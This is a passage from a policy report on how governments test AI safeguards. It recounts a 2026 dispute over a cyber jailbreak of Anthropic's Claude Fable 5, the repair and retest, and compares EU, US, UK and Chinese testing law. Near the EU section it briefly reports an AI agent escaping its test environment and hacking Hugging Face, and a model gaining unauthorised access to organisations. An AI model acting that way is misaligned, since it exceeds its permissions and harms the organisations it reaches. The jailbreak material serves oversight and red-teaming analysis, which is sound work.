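| The company's answer | Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The company never refused to fix anything, and explained why the finding was minor |

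Some of these contradictions may come from different interpretations of the same conversation. If a company explains at length why a finding is minor, an official who wants the product withdrawn may well take that as a refusal. Kahn adds that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic had known about the finding.

Anthropic could not have made a lasting repair in 90 minutes; it announced its new classifier 18 days later. It might have been able to block far more cybersecurity requests for a few days, as it was already doing with nearly all biology requests, and leave the rest of the product running. Neither side mentions such a proposal in its account.

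Officials had some reason to act quickly. On the afternoon of 12 June they could not be sure how far the technique reached, several companies had raised concerns, and the firm assuring them that it was minor stood to lose money from a shutdown. They could easily have defended suspending Fable for a day or two while government testers checked the finding, but keeping it offline for almost three weeks without publishing a reason is harder to defend.

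### What evidence the government shared

Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

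On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls.

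Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, faced similar questions at a House hearing in July. He testified that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the rules did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. His answer leaves open whether CAISI had tested Amazon's technique before Lutnick sent the letter.

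### The reported demand for a guarantee

According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted during the talks on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but the evidence for this is thin. Sacks publicly described a narrower condition, saying the administration wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had patched this particular jailbreak. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change in the company's attitude might be enough if a jailbreak-proof model was impossible. Someone in the government may have asked for a guarantee, but the department eventually lifted the controls without one, while Anthropic was still maintaining that no model can be made fully resistant.

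Security experts consider such a guarantee impossible because nobody knows a general technical fix for jailbreaks, and a developer can train a model against only some of the ways to word a request. Cybersecurity is harder still because defenders and attackers both start by finding the flaw. Moussouris argues that no developer can remove the ability Amazon used without making the model worse at fixing software.

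Anthropic warned that a standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it to every company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, which supports the argument.

### The repair and the retest

The order also affected the NSA, which was using the latest Mythos model. On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day with a new classifier.

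Anthropic trained this classifier specifically on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, among other models, could identify the same flaws. If it answers the request, the user may get much the same help as Amazon's researchers did. The classifier is still useful because it stops people from using the technique to apply Fable's greater abilities to harder targets, but it does much less to keep people from getting the reported output.

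The fix also caused more false positives in routine coding. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the fix did weaken the model for defenders. In a later article, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" for blocking defenders.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Its verdict is public only through Anthropic, which says that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". "They" covers both versions, so the Commerce Department's own testers apparently thought highly of the safeguards Fable had when the department restricted it. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, so this is not necessarily a contradiction, but it makes the verdict hard to use as evidence that the repair was necessary.

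CAISI could run Amazon's technique against both versions with the same code to confirm the original finding and measure how much the repair helped. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 independent attempts without a single success to support a block rate of over 99%, and more if some attempts succeeded. CAISI could also try close variations on the technique to see whether Anthropic had repaired the weakness or only blocked one way of exploiting it. A retest like this couldn't rule out an unrelated jailbreak, or show how dangerous the original one was unless the testers compared Fable's output with that of weaker models.

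Neither Anthropic nor CAISI has published the number of attempts, the variations they tried or the change in false positives. Two weeks later, FAR.AI looked for a universal jailbreak in the repaired model and did not find one. That result is some independent support for the safeguards as a whole, but little for this repair, because Amazon's technique was narrow.

### Anthropic's promises to the government

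When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with company staff to help. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them independently test the new safeguards it builds in response. It promised computing power for government research and early access to its reports on misuse.

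Lutnick set his own conditions in a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Anthropic must work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and tell it about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments.

Earlier access might not have prevented the June dispute. According to Anthropic, the US government had already helped attack Fable's safeguards before launch, and the two sides still disagreed about what counted as a serious failure. Sharing repaired safeguards so they can be tested addresses what went wrong more directly. But Anthropic did not specify how early it would give access or who would decide whether a model qualifies.

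Anthropic also opened a channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to AI Frontiers, researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same technique to other developers, but Anthropic doesn't pay them, and the channel doesn't cover jailbreaks related to biological or chemical weapons.

### What a prepared regulator would have had

In June 2026 the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. If they had had one, they could have first asked whether Amazon's technique gave an attacker anything new, and run the comparison with weaker models before the order instead of after it. They would also have had to decide in advance whether to rate the output alone or the abilities the technique might expose.

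The regulator would also have needed the exact prompts and code, the model version, the number of attempts and the complete answers, so that others could reproduce the result. It could share these in confidence with the developer and a second team of testers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and a search of those records might have shown whether anyone had already used the technique on a real target. Its public statements do not mention such a search.

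A retest procedure would have specified who would test the fix and what counted as a pass, including a limit on new false positives, before anyone started work on it. Anthropic would then have known what standard it had to meet, and the government could have published a short result without revealing the jailbreak technique.

Finally, the government needed something between a phone call and a worldwide ban. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) suggests that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no option except private, one-off orders. Senator Mark Warner called for Congress to set up a transparent process for testing and approving models. Anthropic, for its part, proposes to start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks. A graded set of responses might look like this invented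 example:

| What government testers find | Response |
|---|---|
| The jailbreak gives only what weaker public models already give | The developer records it and deals with it in a normal update |
| It gives new help with a few specific tasks | The developer blocks those tasks within days, and the testers check the repair |
| It gives new help across a whole area, but nobody appears to be using it | The developer sends all requests in that area to a weaker model until a repair passes the retest |
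| It gives new help across a whole area, and attackers are using it | The developer suspends the model |

Amazon's finding belongs in the top row if Anthropic described it correctly and in the third row if the officials did. In either case, a complete shutdown would have required evidence that attackers were using the technique.

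## What governments may demand in law

The US government used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Congress had passed no law that required Anthropic to test its safeguards or let officials test them. Other governments have gone further, though only the EU's law expressly requires developers to test their own models by attacking them.

| | Must the developer test its safeguards? | Must an outsider test them? | May the state test them? | What can follow a failure? |
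|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for the most capable models | Only under a voluntary code, with exceptions | Yes | Required repairs, withdrawal, fines |
| US, federal | No | No | If the developer agrees | No set procedure |
| California | It must publish a testing policy and follow it | No | No | Fines for breaking its own policy |
| New York, from 2027 | Much as in California | No | No | Fines for missing or false disclosures |
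| UK | No | No | If the developer agrees | Nothing specific to safeguards |
| China | Yes, for chatbots offered to the public | No | Yes | Refused registration, suspension |

### The EU's duty to test

*Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect their models against theft.

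The duty covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that 5 to 15 developers would have to comply, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

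Article 55 sets no pass mark and doesn't mention hours of red-teaming, attack success rates or universal jailbreaks. A developer would breach it by failing to look properly for jailbreaks or by doing too little after finding one, but finding one is not itself a breach.

A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the relevant part of the code, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The code lists jailbreaks and retraining as examples of such pressure and instructs developers to consider how they release the model.

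That standard is hard for open-weight models to meet, since a few retraining steps can remove trained refusals. A developer could try to meet it by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or argue that its model isn't capable enough to need strong safeguards.

The code also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the misusers the developer is worried about. The more a release decision depends on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, with an allowance for the chance that someone gets round the safeguards.

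The meaning of "sufficiently robust" is therefore open to argument. xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025, and a year later FAR.AI broke its Grok 4.5 at very little cost. It's hard to see how that model could meet the standard on dangerous subjects. Models that cost thousands of dollars to break are harder to judge, and the code sets no numerical threshold for the AI Office to apply to them.

### Outside testers and the two exceptions

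The Act doesn't require developers to use outside testers. *Recital 114*, part of its explanatory preamble, refers to adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A developer that hasn't signed the code could argue that its own staff's tests are enough.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own teams, test the model before release. They must give these evaluators enough time and suitable access, which may include access to the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, far more than outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

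There are two ways out of the outside test. The developer can skip it if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To claim this, the developer must show that:

- the new model opens up no materially different route to the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or minor differences;
- nothing known about its abilities, behaviour or safeguards makes the risk materially greater.

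The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so it usually can't choose a rival's closed model. The exception doesn't cover models that clearly advance the state of the art, and it mostly helps developers of smaller or cheaper versions of existing models.

The word "known" is the weak point, because a developer learns about a gap in a new model's safeguards only if somebody looks for one. Standard tests can measure a model's abilities, but those scores would not have shown, for example, that Grok 4.5 was better protected than Grok 4.3 only in biology. An exemption from outside testing makes such a gap harder to find.

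The other exception applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must treat the missing test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model. Developers set the pay and confidentiality terms themselves, so one could make an unattractive offer, find no evaluator, and still qualify for the exception.

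After release, the code still requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. Signatories may not sue these evaluators or cut off their access for testing or publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules on user data, public safety and disclosure. This protection may be the code's most useful provision for researchers whose accounts have been banned during a test. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

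### What the AI Office can test itself

Under *Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, the AI Office can start by demanding the records of a developer's adversarial tests and any other information it needs to judge compliance.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the developer's answers to its questions aren't enough. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member states' representatives, but doesn't need the developer's consent. The European Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

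The European Commission set detailed rules in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Testers may get the model's parameters, its source code and access to the computers that run it. Their access can include everything the developer's own employees have, so the Commission can ask for a version without safeguards if staff use one.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the test. Otherwise a company could watch the testers' attacks and block them before the test was finished.

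Outside experts have to be independent of every AI developer, not only the one under examination. The Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, as well as any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract doesn't automatically rule someone out. This flexibility is useful because people gain practice at breaking leading models partly by working for the companies that make them. The developer may object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

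Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers reach companies based outside the EU. Article 92 does not create an approval step, although the summary of Stan's article describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release. Signatories of the code must prepare a report on a model and its safeguards for the AI Office before launch, but they don't have to wait for the office to test the model.

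### Repairs, recalls and fines

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a developer to repair a model, restrict its sale, withdraw it, or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined.

The EU AI Act lets the Commission ask developers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but gives it no matching power for Article 55, which contains the duty to test. The Commission can apparently demand better safeguards only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The power to withdraw or recall a model requires no such evaluation or finding, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

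Under a literal reading of Article 93, the Commission could recall a model without an evaluation but couldn't order a repair without one. In practice, it would struggle to show that a recall was necessary if a repair would solve the problem. It can also avoid the difficulty by negotiating with the developer, since the article lets it make the developer's promises binding.

Fines do cover Article 55. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, and the upper limit is

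maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

The maximum fine is 3% of turnover for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing access to a model, even if the model's safeguards would have passed every test.

A fine takes time because the Commission must first present preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the amount. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest under the Act, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market on the basis of an apparent breach, even before it opens formal proceedings.

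A European official responding to something like the Fable 5 report would thus have to identify a likely violation of the AI Act. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave less explanation than that. A developer might still contest the emergency power in court, because Articles 91 to 93 don't mention interim measures and Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings.

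### The first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

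The European Commission asked AI developers how much access they gave outside evaluators, how they handled outside safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model's use after release. It also asked how they would stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

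Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests covering safety, security and copyright. According to Euractiv's interview, however, the 30-odd companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, while only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer the safety questions. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in close contact with other developers.

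Over the summer, other incidents then drew attention away from jailbreaks. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

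Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, possibly because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This disagreement matters less for jailbreaks of a public chatbot, which is clearly on the market.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also summarises an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. They want the Commission to go beyond asking questions and start evaluating models, with fines and removal from the market where needed. Their main complaint is that the strictest duties still rest on developers' own declarations. That is a fair description of information requests,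 which can reveal whether a company tested its safeguards and what it found. To learn whether the safeguards work, the AI Office would have to evaluate the models under Article 92.

### American agreements and disclosure laws

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose duties on companies only where the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. Officials treated Fable 5 as the order's first test, but when they wanted the model withdrawn ten days later, they used export law.

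CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first of these with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, gaining access to major models before and after release. A developer that offered CAISI less access would not be breaking a testing law. Anthropic, at least, might still hesitate to do so, because Lutnick could reimpose the export controls.

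State law is more specific, but it deals mainly with disclosure. The main duties in California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, check whether their safeguards work and use third parties in doing so. When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to involve any.

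The company must then follow its own framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. This makes published promises enforceable but also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

SB 53 addresses the uplift question in its definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". The baseline therefore includes search engines and libraries but not other chatbots, so a developer can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's model gives them too. That settles one of the disputes over Anthropic's draft severity scale, at least in California. Much of what GAO's investigators collected for their attack plans was public information, however, so it might fall outside the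 definition.

The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, but these mostly involve actual harm, stolen parameters or a model escaping control. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone is hurt would usually not have to be reported.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced this ban with weaker duties, close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An executive order from December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy,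 so the future of both states' laws is uncertain.

In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Mills reports that it would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, but its sponsors can reintroduce it. Both are Democrats, and their party will control both chambers in the new session.

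### Britain's voluntary access

In July 2024 the British government announced that it would seek to regulate developers of the most powerful models by law. UK AISI still can't make a developer grant access, test its safeguards, delay a release or repair a weakness. It can publish what it finds and attack a public product from an ordinary account.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let the institute examine their safeguards from the inside, so voluntary access has worked better than this suggests. Developers may share more with a partner that helps them repair their products than with an inspector who can fine them.

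But developers can refuse to take part. eWeek has reported that Anthropic kept a Claude model out of the institute's pre-release testing, and British law gave the institute no power to require access. The companies with the weakest safeguards have the most to lose from a test, so a voluntary system is likely to miss some of the products that most need testing. A modest law could keep the present arrangements and add a right of access when a developer refuses.

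### China's question banks

China sets a numerical pass mark. Companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. A national standards committee described the assessment in TC260-003, a technical document it issued in February 2024. Most of that document's content went into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025.

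The company builds several banks of test questions. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and another has at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each:

| Questions | Required result | Errors allowed in a sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| The model should refuse | At least 95% refused | 15 answers |
| The model should answer | At most 5% refused | 15 refusals |

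The limit on false positives is a real strength, and neither Article 55 nor SB 53 sets one.

The standard is, however, a weak test of determined misuse. The 2024 text specifies how many questions a question bank must contain and which subjects it must cover, but sets no minimum for jailbreaks, long conversations or attempts by an adaptive attacker. A company could include disguised requests, but it could also pass with only plain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which performed perfectly on FAR.AI's plain requests but failed against simple attacks, might well pass such a test.

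The questions that a model must refuse also cover different subjects, namely breaches of "core socialist values" and discrimination. These categories include the promotion of terrorism and violence, but they don't separately list help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model could pass by avoiding forbidden political topics and still be useful to someone planning a technical attack.

In China, a company may carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside body. The authorities can also test the product directly. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials were putting batches of questions to companies' models as part of the review. Regulators can refuse to register a public chatbot, order corrections or suspend the service. They could use these powers to demand adversarial testing if they changed the standard.

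### Proposals to make outside testing compulsory

International agreements have so far required little beyond what developers already do voluntarily. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Like the preamble to the EU's Act, it doesn't specify who decides when an outside test is appropriate, so in practice the developer will usually decide.

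Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would require leading developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The law would also let the government block dangerous training and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

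David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The charge has some force, because much of a test's cost is fixed. Suppose an outside test takes ten specialists 20 working days at $2,000 a day each:

10 × 20 × $2,000 = $400,000

A cost of $400,000 would be 0.004% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 8% for one that earns $5 million. Anthropic and OpenAI have already built the safeguards that such a test would check, so requiring it would cost them less than it would cost rivals that have not.

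Exempting small companies, as California does with its revenue threshold, would remove much of the burden. But a small developer might release a very capable model, and the developer's revenue wouldn't limit the harm a misuser could do with it. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would follow the risk more closely. The EU's code applies to small developers but lets them ask the AI Office for support or resources to arrange an outside test.

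Open-weight models are a harder problem, because a law requiring safeguards to survive retraining might prevent anyone from releasing the parameters of a highly capable model. That would benefit companies that sell access to closed models. A law that only required developers to commission and publish a test would favour those companies less. It would also put pressure on large companies, since the closed models whose safeguards failed in FAR.AI's comparison came from Google and xAI.

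## Whether governments have the people, access and methods

The European Union can require developers to provide models for testing, but it has only a small unit to test them. Britain has one of the largest government testing teams, but developers can refuse to give it access. The United States is home to most of the leading developers, yet its public testing body has far less money than Britain's.

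### How many people can test a model

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 staff in the AI Office's evaluation unit in late July, days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. That number excludes the rest of the AI Office and doesn't show how many of the 36 can attack a model themselves, rather than review documents or manage contracts.

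Reported staff totals for UK AISI range from roughly 100 to about 250. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May carried by The Star, gives the lower figure. UK AISI's website mentions more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the lower total probably covers only technical staff and the higher one may cover all staff.

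The AI Security Institute says its technical team has grown quickly, from a little over 30 researchers in May 2024. But the team also studies political persuasion, loss of control over AI systems and society's resilience to them, so only some of its members work on attacking safeguards. The figures of 250 and 36 are not directly comparable, because the first covers a whole institute and the second covers one unit of a larger office.

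For CAISI, the budget gives an upper limit. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million for fiscal 2026 and the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year:

$15 million ÷ $350,000 ≈ 43 people

The real number must be lower, because CAISI also has to pay for computing and contractors.

Testing also requires people who can tell whether an answer about a weapon is right. UK AISI recruits some of its staff from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. IFP expects CAISI to develop its weapons tests with the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. The EU has no weapons laboratories of its own, so the AI Office would have to borrow such experts from member states or hire them under contract.

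Many of these experts need security clearance, and their results may be classified. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. According to the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Secrecy lets testers use real intelligence about attackers, but it means outsiders cannot check the results.

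### Money, computing and pay

The Star contrasts £360 million of backing for the British institute with about $10 million for CAISI in 2026. This exaggerates the gap, because £360 million is more than five times the £66 million a year that UK AISI reports. The annual figures are easier to compare:

| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, or about $88 million | The whole institute |
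| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027 | $28 million | The administration's request to Congress |
| CAISI, IFP's estimate of need | $84 million a year | Every task the administration's AI Action Plan gives it |

Britain therefore spends about six times as much. In October 2026 it promised another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period the money covers.

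Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged the shortage in January, telling Congress that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish CAISI in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The 2027 request from NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would expand CAISI but cut NIST's laboratory budget from $844 million to $729 million, leaving NIST with fewer scientists to lend to CAISI.

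Computing matters more in testing than it used to. An AI agent's measured ability changed when UK AISI let it use more computation in a test, so a tester who can't afford long runs may underestimate what someone misusing a model would gain from a jailbreak. UK AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. IFP budgets computing at 8% of CAISI's staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million a year even in its $84 million plan.

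Pay is a problem for both the UK and the US. Apart from senior leaders, UK AISI's staff earn at most £145,000, or about £187,000 with the institute's 28.97% pension contribution. Some of its researchers gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what they called a government "tour of duty". In the US, IFP's budget for CAISI assumes $195,200 per technical staff member.

Low pay hurts this work in particular because, as FAR.AI's tests of Grok 4.5 showed, an expert finds far more jailbreaks than a random search does. A team that loses its two best red-teamers may lose most of its ability to judge a strong product, even if its headcount hardly changes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has recruited well so far, but staff who join for a tour of duty eventually leave.

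### Access that others can withdraw

None of the three bodies is guaranteed time with a new model before its release. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Two weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep the new models from the British testers until American authorities had tested them. A senior official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

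The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That is sensible for models that can find software flaws, but British testers cannot influence a release if the American tests finish on launch day. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of the most advanced models.

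The administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted only weeks, but it covered several major releases. A British law requiring access would help when a developer refuses, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. It would help much less against a request from Washington, because the developer would have to disobey one of the two governments or delay its British launch.

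Even when a developer cooperates, it controls much of the test, including how deeply testers can access the model and for how long. Testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. UK AISI's researchers also don't receive information about how the leading models are trained, so they can't easily tell whether a developer trained a model on the test questions.

### What testers publish

UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Some secrecy is needed to avoid helping people misuse models, but the institute has also tended not to name the products when it publishes how long their safeguards took to break. It names models when it reports their cyber abilities, so it could presumably name them in these results too without revealing how the safeguards were broken.

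In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the work continue. In July, CAISI still released a joint assessment with UK AISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It had previously published evaluations of DeepSeek's models.

Government testing therefore tells the public more about open-weight Chinese models than about closed American ones. Testers can download an open-weight model without permission, and American officials have little reason to protect a Chinese company's reputation. Government testers have mostly withheld the names of closed American products that failed safeguard tests. A company choosing between Grok and Claude would have learned more from FAR.AI, a nonprofit, than from either government.

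There is no documented case of UK AISI softening a result to keep its access. It has reported major gaps in every leading model it has tested, which a captured institution would be unlikely to do. Depending on developers for access is more likely to affect what a tester agrees to leave out, and outsiders would rarely notice an omission.

Personal and financial ties to AI companies add to the worry. UK AISI's chief technology officer and chief scientist both used to work at OpenAI, and its chair sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from committee chair Chi Onwurah to the AI minister, objects to the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, taking a senior role at Anthropic and planning to keep both positions. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits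 for using their models, while the Treasury is putting in £100 million. The laboratory won't test safeguards, but a government that relies on such gifts may hesitate to embarrass the donors.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes a less visible way in which the AI Office depends on developers. The office can demand documents, but developers decide most of the definitions in them. For example, when OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's dangerous abilities, it took the cautious approach of counting each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Another developer could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look less capable, and still describe its method as standard practice. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of such judgement calls and require every developer to explain its choices. This would take little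 effort and make developers' reports easier to compare.

### Other ways to get a model tested

A government that lacks people or access can have others do some of the work, but each arrangement gives someone a reason to be lenient or to exaggerate.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private tester hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | A harsh report may cost the tester its next contract |
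| Accredited tester assigned by a regulator | The regulator | Developers, through a levy | The tester may sell them other services |
| Red team under government contract | The government | Taxpayers | The same team may also work for developers |
| Independent researchers | Themselves | Employers, grants or bounties | Dramatic claims bring attention |
| Officials based inside companies | The government | Taxpayers or a levy | Officials may adopt the company's view or want a job there |
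| Joint testing by several governments | Each government | Each government | Trade and diplomacy |
| Covert checks of public products | A regulator or public auditor | Taxpayers | The agency may want a striking result |

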